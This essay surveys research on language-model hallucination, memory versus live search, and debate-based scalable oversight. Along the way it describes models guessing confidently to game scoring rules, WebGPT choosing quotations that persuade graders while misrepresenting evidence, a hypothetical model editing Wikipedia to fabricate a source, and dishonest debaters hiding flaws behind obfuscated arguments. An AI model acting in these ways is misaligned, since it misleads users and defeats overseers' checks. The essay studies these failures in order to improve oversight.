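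A model can learn to guess even if its training text contains no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After initial training, a model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. The result builds on work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. It assumes that the model's probabilities broadly match the frequencies in its training text, so it doesn't apply to a model that always says "I don't know" and therefore makes no errors.

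Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. It behaved like the model that picks labels at random in the 0.95 and 0.05 example, except that it had about 365 possible answers instead of two.

Later training could teach models not to answer when they are unsure, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most tests encourage guessing, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. They gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions and told them how answers would be scored. When a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many points as a correct answer gained, all four models would have scored higher by never answering. For the smaller penalty, this means that fewer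 than 75 percent of the answers each model gave were correct.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this account. It attributes hallucination to the nature of generative models, and criticises the assumption that they contain a form of knowledge about the world that errors merely distort. For a model predicting research, the dispute matters mainly for how easily developers can stop it from presenting guesses as confident predictions. Better scoring might lower a prediction from 0.95 to a 0.5 that reflects the model's uncertainty, but it can't reveal which label the research would have supported.

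### A library with a closing date

A language model has read far more than any fact-checker, so its memory can replace a lot of research, but that memory includes nothing published after its training ended. Jacobson's article about Romney has been public since 2012, and a model trained since then may well have read it. If so, the model could give the verdict without searching, because its stored knowledge K includes Jacobson's research. This makes old fact-checks a misleading test, since a model may do very well on them and still lack the information to judge a new claim a politician makes this morning.

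In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much of its stored knowledge a model can use. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and let it continue. To check whether the model could recall the fact in other contexts, they asked four differently worded questions, two of them in the reverse direction (for example, asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played).

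GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking before they answered, they couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts. When allowed to think, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. These recall failures are part of the reasoning gap, and a closed tree can reduce them. Models also had more trouble producing the answers to reverse questions than to direct ones, but they recognised them just as easily in a multiple-choice test. This supports having some nodes list candidate answers for others to recognise.

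The facts in this test were close to ideal for a library, however, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that don't change, from a source that developers are likely to include in training. Even so, the leading models recalled rare facts much less reliably than popular ones, often by more than 25 percentage points, although they had stored nearly as many of the rare facts.

On harder questions, memory is a much poorer substitute for research. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge across many fields, the two most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, each answered 39 percent of the questions correctly. On the rest, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer rather than declining 64 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 81 percent of the time, so GPT-5 was wrong on about half of all the questions. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57 percent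 correctly but still gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of the rest.

*HalluLens* (2025) lists questions about recent events and rarely mentioned facts among those that models tend to make up answers to. A model can't learn from its training what was published after that training ended. One that finished training in the summer of 2010 could have learned the official count of jobs lost in Ohio, but not the revision made that October. Private and local facts may never have been in the training data. A patient's latest blood test isn't in any public text, and neither is a hospital ward's month-long closure unless somebody wrote about it online.

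Language models can be overconfident about facts they never learned. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes models trained on biographies of invented people. When asked about people who weren't in the training data, the models gave details with too much confidence, but with less confidence than for people who were. A system could therefore use low confidence as a signal to search.

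Developers can teach a model new facts in later training, but this has side effects. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews evidence that models learn new facts relatively slowly at this stage, and that once they have learned them, they may make more mistakes about facts they already knew. This counts against using distillation to store the results of research, since every round would add more facts.

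Looking something up also helps a model that has already read it. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave small models a passage containing the answer, taken from their own training text. Their average accuracy was 1.9 to 4.4 times as high as when they answered from memory, and smaller models improved more. Leading models store far more, so they probably gain less from rereading familiar text.

### Recording research so that a model can repeat it

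Recording the searches and findings along with the answer solves this problem. A model trained only on questions and labels has to guess what the research found. If each example also includes the findings, the model only has to learn how to judge them. In the example with labels of 0.95 and 0.05, this could reduce the error from 0.2025 to almost zero. For a new question, the model must still make its own external calls and judge the results. From Jacobson's work it could learn to get totals from an independent source, choose the right years and check whether "cut" means raw dollars. It could follow the same steps for another state, where the figure of $27.92 billion wouldn't apply.

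OpenAI built an early system of this kind, in a project that Christiano helped to suggest. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. They recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people searching, following links, scrolling and quoting passages, mostly to answer questions from a Reddit forum that offers simple explanations. The model learned to issue the same commands. At each step it received only a text summary of its situation, including the question and part of the current page. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer using the passages it had quoted. It searched the live web both in training and in use, so a closing date mattered much less.

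The demonstrators saw essentially the same information as the model, so they had much less hidden knowledge than the expert with the boxes, but they still had their own memories. Someone with medical training might choose a search term for reasons the recording doesn't show, and a model that copied the choice would be imitating knowledge it lacked. The search results would usually show whether the term was good, though, and Ortega and colleagues say this kind of informative observation limits the damage.

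Finding evidence and judging it are different skills that developers can train separately. Nakano and colleagues noticed that the writing stage explained slightly more of the variation in answers' scores than the browsing stage, although writing took far fewer steps. So in one form of training, they had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotations after each full practice run, which made that training about twice as efficient.

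*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) separates judgment from memory by training small models on anonymised text, so that they store very few facts. Without supporting text, one of these models answered 3.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 40.3 percent for an ordinary model of the same design. With supporting text, the models' confidence matched their accuracy better than that of ordinary models, with an average mismatch of 0.091 instead of 0.128 in one comparison. A model that remembers little may therefore judge evidence well, but it would have to look up nearly everything.

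Deciding when to search is a third skill. Developers could collect training data for it by having a model answer each question twice, once from memory and once with the findings, and recording whether the findings improved the answer enough to justify the search. At run time, the decision depends on whether the model can recognise that its memory is unreliable, since a model that answers confidently when it doesn't know will skip searches it needs. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models with modest knowledge but few confident errors, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may be particularly suitable for sending questions to the right tools.

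Training the skills separately also requires knowing which one failed. *AgentHallu* (2026) collects 693 recordings of AI agents at work and traces errors to individual steps, such as planning, retrieving information, reasoning or using a tool. Even human annotators had difficulty agreeing on which step caused an error.

General-purpose models with search tools have since replaced WebGPT. Developers rely less on recordings of people browsing and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts research tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks to train deep research, an agent it released in February 2025. This method largely removes the problem of the hidden expert, because the model learns from its own searches instead of copying someone who knew more. But its searches may no longer resemble a person's,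 which weakens the safety argument for imitating people's judgments at every step.

Reinforcement learning also makes the quality of the grading more important. The people who compared WebGPT's answers checked them against the passages it quoted, without doing their own research. This made their job easier and more consistent, but Nakano and colleagues warned that it encouraged the model to pick passages that graders would find convincing, even if they misrepresented the evidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because if "I don't know" earns nothing, a model whose search has failed still gets the best expected score by making up an answer.

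Live access brings a risk that a stored library doesn't have. Nakano and colleagues imagined a model that edits Wikipedia to create a convincing source for its own answer. WebGPT couldn't do this directly, because it could only send searches and follow existing links. A system that requests records or interviews people must send messages and fill in forms, so its developers can't rely on such a simple restriction.

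Much research is also hard to record. An interviewer's notes may contain every word of a reference but omit the long pause before "reliable", and a doctor may not write down how ill a patient looked. Suppose the notes indicate the right label, 0.95 or 0.05, only 80 percent of the time. A model that makes the best use of them will have an expected squared error of 0.81 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.13. That is nearly two-thirds of the error it would have without the notes.

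## Checking evidence that no single participant can read in full

An interviewer's notes can be wrong as well as incomplete, and in a large tree almost no participant can tell. A node near the top may base its answer on fifty documents that it has no time to read, so it has to rely on the sentence or two that other nodes report about each.

### Four ways a report can mislead

Suppose the node has asked what happened to Massachusetts's spending between 2002 and 2007. Even if every node reasons well about what it receives, the reply can mislead in four ways:

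| Failure | Example | What more subquestions can expose | When only another external call will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False source | The table of totals contains a wrong figure | Contradictions within the table, or with what nodes already know | When the error fits everything else in the tree |
| Misquotation | The table gives $27.92 billion and the reply gives $27.29 billion | Any difference from a saved copy | When nobody saved a copy, unless the reply contradicts itself |
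| Selective quotation | The reply gives the 0.3 percent fall after inflation and omits the 24 percent rise in raw dollars | Anything omitted from a saved document | When the missing context is in a document nobody saved |
| Missed evidence | No search found a later correction to the totals | Places and search terms that nobody tried | Always, because the correction is still outside the tree |

Misquotation is the easiest error to catch, since a program can compare a quotation with a saved copy character by character. Even without a copy, a node may notice the error. If the reply also says that spending rose 24 percent from $22.47 billion, the figure of $27.29 billion can't be right, because that would be a rise of about 21 percent.

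Detecting selective quotation takes more reading, which a large tree can easily do. Each node can read one page of a 300-page report and check whether anything there changes the meaning of the quotation. This will catch a single page that gives the raw totals. It may miss context spread thinly over twenty pages, because no single page will look important.

Rereading a false source soon stops helping. A forged table whose columns add up looks the same as a genuine one, so a closed tree is as limited in detecting the forgery as it is in finding a missing figure. A second source helps only if it got the figure independently, so ten websites that copied the same press release provide little more evidence than one.

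Some designs avoid the problem by excluding outside evidence. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge of mathematical solutions, in a setting where no participant has search or other tools. If a solution relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, the judge must mark it incorrect, because the system that wrote it might cite results that don't exist. This works for mathematics, where an argument can include its own proof, but not for claims about matters such as a state's spending.

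### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see a small part of an argument can together tell if it is sound. The experiment went like this:

1. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false.
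2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review.
3. A different expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument.
4. Judges who had not read the review each looked at a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged every step.
5. The claim passed only if every step passed.

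The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true. When judges saw a claim without any evidence, their median estimate was 50 percent. Under the most favourable settings, 11 claims passed, 10 of them true, but the other 14 true claims failed. Arguments without subclaims, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, did almost as well, with 11 claims passing, 9 of them true.

These results are weak evidence that the method works. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and under a more ordinary rule only about 60 percent of the claims that passed were true. The experts who wrote the claims were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose, and they picked claims that suited a small tree.

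Under the ordinary rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight cases the judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was absent. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. No subclaim linked the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics, and the reviewer in fact cared about its artistic view of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and the review contained no statement that the evidence was missing.

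True quotations also misled the judges. Ought describes many false claims as more than 60 percent likely given the quotation alone but less than 10 percent likely given the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The review showed in several places that the activists were adults, one of them a college graduate. That context was scattered through a text of up to 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal had room for about 200.

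Ought proposed letting the opposing expert make claims in their own words, support them with quotations, and offer rebuttals, which would bring the method closer to a debate.

### Two debaters and a hidden text

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Debate is well suited to countering selective quotation, because each side gains by showing the judge the passage that the other left out. If one debater quotes the 0.3 percent fall in Massachusetts's spending, the other can win by quoting the two raw totals.

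Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with people as both debaters and judges, many of them from New York University's debating team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge, who had not read it, had to choose between two answers to a question about it. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted to show the judge that it was exact. The judge could stop after any round, with a small penalty for each extra one.

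The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer chosen at random and so is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, even though debates revealed less of the story (3.5 percent on average, compared with 5.8 percent). In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the honest debater could supply that evidence, but in 46 percent of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story.

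When GPT-4 replaced the debaters in this experiment, it debated poorly, and debate had no advantage over consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from GPT-4-Turbo by generating 16 versions of each argument and picking the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time when they saw only the question, 78 percent with one adviser and 88 percent with two debaters. An AI judge scored 48, 54 and 76 percent in the same three conditions. Most of the human judges' improvement therefore came from having any adviser who could quote the text, while most of the AI judge's came from adding an opponent.

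The debates depended on quotations that a program had verified as exact matches to the story, and the instructions told judges to trust only those. AI judges did worse when debaters argued without quotations and best when debaters provided only quotations, since free argument made it easier to defend the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

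*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared judges that lacked information with judges that lacked skill. In three of its nine sets of questions, only the debaters could see an article containing the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters but was often a weaker model. Debate clearly helped most judges that couldn't see the article, although the weakest model gained nothing. When the judge had the same material, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

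Even the weakest judges did best when they could read the article themselves. A tree should therefore use debate only for material that no single node has time to read. Khan and colleagues left open how well debate works when the evidence is as large as a scientific literature.

### Debaters with search results, and judges with nothing hidden from them

These experiments used models that developers have long since replaced. They also used fictional stories, so quotations could be selective but the source couldn't be false. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues came closer to real research in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They collected Google results, both reliable and misleading, on 121 claims about COVID-19 and gave the results to GPT-4o to cite in debates. The human judges could question the debaters but couldn't open the sources.

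Judges were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate and 60.0 percent after hearing a single adviser. Some of that difference may be due to the judges, because Rahman and colleagues chose the debate judges from those who had given the most thoughtful answers in the single-adviser sessions. It is safer to compare each group's accuracy before and after the sessions, which rose by about 7 points with debate and fell by about 1 with a single adviser. GPT-4o had also expanded the short extracts that Google returned, so any error it introduced would have reached the judge as a citation.

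*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. The debaters had no special text to quote, and the judges were people without expertise in the topics. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a real improvement but only 7.6 percentage points above chance.

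| Experiment with human judges | What the debaters could show | Accuracy with one adviser (%) | Accuracy with debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Exact quotations from a story | about 50 → 74 | about 50 → 84 |
| Khan and colleagues | Exact quotations from a story | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations to pages, some of them false | 61 → 60 | 63 → 70 |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments from the model's own knowledge | 51 → 49 | 41 → 58 |

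The questions and judges differed too much between rows for a strict comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect if much of debate's value comes from giving judges evidence they can trust.

More recent work has begun to identify when debate can also help a judge who lacks only skill. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems and another criticise the solution, while a weaker judge saw everything. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present, summarising the objection when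 it should have tested it.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the same mistake would be serious in a tree, where participants receive every answer from below as someone else's report. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a tree could get most of the benefit from a single independent critic.

*VeRA* (2026) reports a larger gain on mathematics problems, again with nothing hidden. When a single GPT-5.2 judge assessed 195 proposed answers, 55.1 percent of the ones it accepted were correct, compared with 92.5 percent with debate. But the debate system used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so some of the gain may come from more checking.

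Debate therefore helps most reliably when the judge lacks information and the debaters can prove what they show. Debate has a harder time making up for a judge's lack of skill, because the judge needs some skill to use the debaters' help.

### How few questions the judge has to ask

The theory of debate suggests that a judge can rely on a vast body of research while checking almost none of it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the debaters and the judge can all query an oracle. The oracle stands for human judgement and any other outside feedback, such as search results, sensor readings, or the output of another program.

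In the simplest case, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, and the debate goes as follows:

1. Debater A carries out all T steps of the research, querying the oracle as often as necessary, and writes down every step.
2. Debater B goes through the record and names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone.

If A has made a mistake, an honest B can name it, and if A has made none, every step B could name will pass. The judge needs a constant number of oracle queries, whether there are a thousand steps or a billion. The judge's working time grows only with the logarithm of T, while the debaters' grows slightly faster than T.

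People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow an oracle whose answers vary. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B objects, people look at that one study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The number of queries the judge needs is now proportional to K², however many steps there are, where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the oracle. If the probability of every oracle answer shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kε. This greatly reduces the number of queries if K is small. But if small errors in each of 1,000 steps could add up to overturn the conclusion, K may be close to 1,000, and K² would be about a million, far more than the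 number of steps.

A constant amount of work can also be large. With K = 1, the protocol's printed numbers require about 20 million samples of the disputed step. A version that the team checked by computer uses different numbers, and in practice 72 people would usually be enough to estimate a share near 3/4 to within 10 percentage points. The theorem describes how the judge's work grows with the research, but anyone building a real system would have to find out how much work that is.

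Several assumptions matter for outside research:

- The debaters can query the oracle too. During training, this means that they predict its answers from what they have learned. This may work for people's opinions of a study, but for facts in an unread archive the debaters have to make the external calls themselves, so debate saves the judge's calls and not theirs.
- A can write the research out in steps that a person could check in full, given enough time. A doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks doesn't fit this well.
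- The oracle is right, apart from random variation. If the official table is wrong, the judge will query it, find that A reported it correctly, and approve a false total. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave oracles that give wrong answers to some queries as an open problem.

Writing out every step may be impractical, so A could instead split the question into subclaims and B could choose one to examine further. A dishonest A can defeat this by splitting an easy question into very hard subclaims. Both debaters may know that one subclaim is false without being able to tell which, so B picks a true one and loses. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which came up in early debate experiments as well as in theory.

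Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that B only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. A must then pick a subclaim and argue that B's estimate is too high or too low. If A can't point to a bad estimate, B wins. If A is dishonest, it therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw so well that nobody can find it.

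A drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent subclaims all to be true. If each has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of about 0.37, but if each has a probability of 0.98, this falls to about 0.13. B can't estimate probabilities that precisely, so A can't win with such an argument. A's case must be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. (An early version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, since corrected.) Evidence from several independent sources often meets this condition, while a long chain of inferences often doesn't.

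The theory may eventually need only one debater. Classic results show that a single powerful system can convince a much weaker checker that a long computation was done correctly, but some of the main results don't hold when the computation uses an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-system protocols for these computations.

### When neither debater has the decisive fact

In the experiments with stories, the debaters had the whole text, and the answer was in it. Researchers have no guarantee that their sources contain the answer. If neither debater has found a correction to the Massachusetts totals, another round of argument won't produce it, and the judge may become more confident in the wrong figure. The danger continues after training in Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's scheme, where a trained system runs debates without a human judge and accepts A's answer unless B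 objects. B may stay silent because A is right, or because B has missed the same document A did.

Two debaters can also find a correction between them without the judge seeing it. Suppose each has a 0.7 chance of finding it, independently of the other. The chance that at least one finds it is 0.91. But the debater whose case it damages has no reason to mention it, so the judge sees it only if the other debater finds it. The probability of that is 0.7, the same as if only that debater had searched. Developers could solve this by saving everything either debater retrieves in a store that both can read. But if the debaters are copies of one model and use the same search terms, they will mostly miss the same documents, and a shared store won't help much.

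A claim that no relevant document exists is especially hard to check. Suppose someone reports that none of the 10,000 documents in an archive mentions a correction. If exactly one does, a judge who reads 100 at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it, and would need to read 9,500 for a 95 percent chance. Sampling is much better at testing whether relevant documents are common. If 100 of the 10,000 mentioned a correction, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

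Debate does far better than sampling here, provided that B has read the whole archive. If B finds a correction, B names the document, and the judge can settle the question by opening it, which takes one external call. If B finds nothing, the judge learns only that B's search failed. The main results on prover-estimator debate apply to questions where both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof that someone could check efficiently. A single document proves that a correction exists. The full list of a complete archive's contents can prove that there isn't one, but nobody has a full list of everything in the world that might be relevant.

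A failed search for a correction is evidence that none exists, and a good report would indicate how strong that evidence is. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a correction exists, and a search would find an existing correction 80 percent of the time. After one failed search the chance falls to about 8 percent, and after a second, independent failure to less than 2 percent. Nodes can help by working out where a correction would probably have appeared and whether anyone looked there.

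Some evidence is impractical or impossible to collect twice. Asking more people about a flaw in a caffeine study takes minutes, but repeating the study means giving students caffeine for at least six weeks and waiting for their exams. A blood test may use up the sample. In the theory, a judge can query the oracle about a disputed step repeatedly, but in these cases the judge can't query it even once more.

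Researchers can prepare for this before they measure by dividing a blood sample and keeping half, saving the raw output of their instruments, or letting someone from the other side watch. These precautions expose a misreported result, and the spare half can also expose a faulty test. They don't help if a nurse labelled the sample with the wrong patient's name.

When a judge can repeat some measurements but not all of them, occasional checks can still discourage lying. If a debater gains 1 point from a false report and loses 19 when a check exposes it, lying loses points on average once the judge repeats more than one measurement in 20. But this deters only false reports made to win, so an honest mistake in a measurement the judge doesn't repeat will go into the tree unchecked.

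## Measured gains from more thinking and from more information

The reasoning gap and the information gap are hard to measure separately, because people given more time to think usually spend some of it looking things up. In 2018, Evans and colleagues collected fast and slow answers to two tasks, one that people had to do in their heads and one that allowed web search. The answers give a rough idea of what a few minutes of thought or research can achieve.

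In the task without search, people gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another. One question was whether the driving distance between London and Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. A harder one involved multiplying the weight in pounds of $600 worth of quarters by the area of Canada in square miles. People had 15 seconds to give a fast answer. They could then revise it for another 60 seconds, and again for another 180, so a slow answer could take just over four minutes.

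The task with search used claims that PolitiFact, the fact-checking organisation Jacobson wrote for, had already rated, including Rob Portman's claim about Ohio's lost jobs. The three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds, eight minutes in all.

| | Estimates, no lookup | PolitiFact claims, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions or claims | 2,379 | 1,769 |
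| Error of the best prediction method | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Error of always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Error when told the truth and predicting people's average response | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| Error when predicting the truth with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The errors are average squared differences between a prediction and the slow answer a person gave, whether or not that answer was correct. The best method for both tasks was a regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. For PolitiFact claims, it reduced the error only from 0.137, the error from always predicting 50 percent, to 0.123. Knowing whether each claim was true would not have helped much more. Evans and colleagues built a model that used this information to predict the average answer people gave to true claims or to false ones. Its error was 0.112,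 about 82 percent of the error from always predicting 50 percent.

The truth's distance from people's slow answers, 0.242 in the bottom row, is also a measure of how accurate those answers were. Always answering 50 percent would give a distance of 0.25, so people with a search engine and up to eight minutes did barely better than that on the claims in the test set. A person would get about the same score by answering 13 or 87 percent every time and being on the right side 70 percent of the time. People probably learned something, but they became far too confident.

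The slow judgments in this study fall well short of researched judgments. Evans and colleagues found that they differed less from fast judgments than hoped, and recommended tasks that require more thinking and research. People could stop early, so some "slow" judgments may have taken 30 seconds or less.

This similarity weakens one test's apparent support for collecting a few slow labels and many fast ones. The algorithms saw slow answers for only 3 percent of their training cases, along with many fast ones, and the best error for PolitiFact claims rose only from 0.123 to 0.127. If most people give nearly the same answer at both times, a fast label can substitute for a slow one. The test therefore provides little evidence about claims where research changes people's minds, which are the ones that matter here.

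Comparing the two tasks doesn't show the value of search either, because they used different questions and time limits, and Evans and colleagues did not record who searched. They suggested recording it in future work. A better experiment would give all participants the same claims and a randomly chosen half a search engine. Ought's page for the project's code has a suitable example, the headline "San Juan city council votes unanimously to impeach Trump-hating mayor". Some readers would be suspicious of "Trump-hating" without searching, and the experiment would show how much searching helped the others.

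### Fact-checking when the verdict is already online

Researchers can give the same claim to a language model that can search and to one that can't. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 6,137 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they didn't have enough information.

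The score, called macro F1, runs from 0 to 1. For each label, it combines the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct with the share of the label's claims that the model found, and it weights all six labels equally. Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Three additions had very different effects:

- Reasoning models, which think at length before answering, gained only 0.06 on average where they improved at all, and one did 0.03 worse.
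- Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version. Google's Gemini models scored lower with search than without it, and they almost never cited a page.
- Summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, between three and nine per claim, added 0.26 to 0.66 for the standard models. GPT-4o reached 0.90.

Information therefore seems to matter far more than thinking, and DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment supports this conclusion less well than it appears to. OpenAI's reasoning models also differed from GPT-4o in their training, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of more thinking. Search often led straight to the answer, since GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was checking in 46 percent of cases.

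The summaries made the task even easier, because each ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When a model received six summaries, the right one was among them 98 percent of the time, so the model could do very well by finding it and copying the last line. GPT-4o's score of only 0.90 is a little surprising. To test whether models can judge evidence, DeVerna and colleagues would have had to remove the verdicts. Their results apply to a tree that can consult a judgment someone else has already researched, which isn't available for a new claim.

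### Finding the right document

BrowseComp, a test that Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are easy to check but very hard to find. GPT-4o answered 0.6 percent of them correctly from memory and 1.9 percent with browsing. OpenAI's o1, which reasoned at length but could not browse, answered 9.9 percent. Deep research, an agent that OpenAI trained to do both, answered 51.5 percent. Browsing helped little when a model didn't know how to pursue an answer, and long reasoning without browsing still answered few questions correctly. But OpenAI had trained deep research on this kind of question, so combining reasoning with browsing doesn't explain the whole difference. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

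The web changes daily, which makes such results hard to repeat. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore paired 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. It includes the documents that support each answer, about six per question, and many others that look relevant but don't help. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking that the supporting documents were sufficient. The team could then change the search engine while keeping the model, questions and documents the same.

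| What the model could use | GPT-4.1, correct (%) | Qwen3-32B, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search by matching words | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 35.4 | 10.4 |
| The same, and the option to open whole documents | 43.6 | 11.7 |
| All the supporting documents, with no need to search | 93.5 | 83.3 |

When given the evidence, GPT-4.1 got only 6.5 percent of the questions wrong, and people who reviewed those errors confirmed that the documents were sufficient. Most of its failures when it had to search came from not finding the right pages. The gap between the two models was also much smaller when neither had to search, which suggests that much of the difference between a strong researcher and a weak one is the ability to choose what to look for.

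The jump to 93.5 percent reflects both the value of the information and the value of the reasoning needed to select it. Chen and colleagues assembled the documents by giving OpenAI's o3 model the answers and asking it to search for evidence that supported them. Supplying those documents removes a step that a researcher would have to do without knowing the answer, which is recognising which six documents out of 100,000 matter.

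Another of their experiments shows how closely thinking and information are connected. With the better search engine, raising the thinking setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B model from low to high increased its accuracy from 24.9 to 42.9 percent. The model's searches per question also rose from 2.2 to 18.4, and the share of supporting documents it found rose from 22.5 to 52.6 percent. Much of the benefit of extra thinking probably came from the extra evidence it led to, and a closed tree would miss that part of the benefit.

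A collection built around the answers may also be easier to search than the web. When Chen and colleagues added more than nine million other documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the better search engine fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent. Researchers still use the original collection, and *CORE* (2026) also tests agents on 57 of the questions with a separately built collection of 553 million documents.

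### Forecasts with and without search

Questions about the future avoid the problem of published verdicts, provided that the forecaster sees nothing from after the forecast date. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight models to answer 287 yes-or-no questions as if it were 1 July 2026. The answers became known after that date. One question was whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6 percent. The models' training data ended before the forecast date, so they could not remember the outcomes.

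Each model answered under four conditions, using memory alone, an archive, live web search, or both the archive and live search. The archive held about 20 million news pages saved before the forecast date, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. For live search, another model read each page without knowing the question and withheld it if it contained information from after the forecast date or if its date was unclear. It withheld 16 percent of pages.

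Wang and colleagues report scores as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average squared error. Converting the scores back to B lets us distinguish between what the models achieved from memory and what research added. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent has a B of 0.25.

| Model | Error from memory | Error with archive and web | Improvement on 0.25 from memory | Further improvement from research |
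|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

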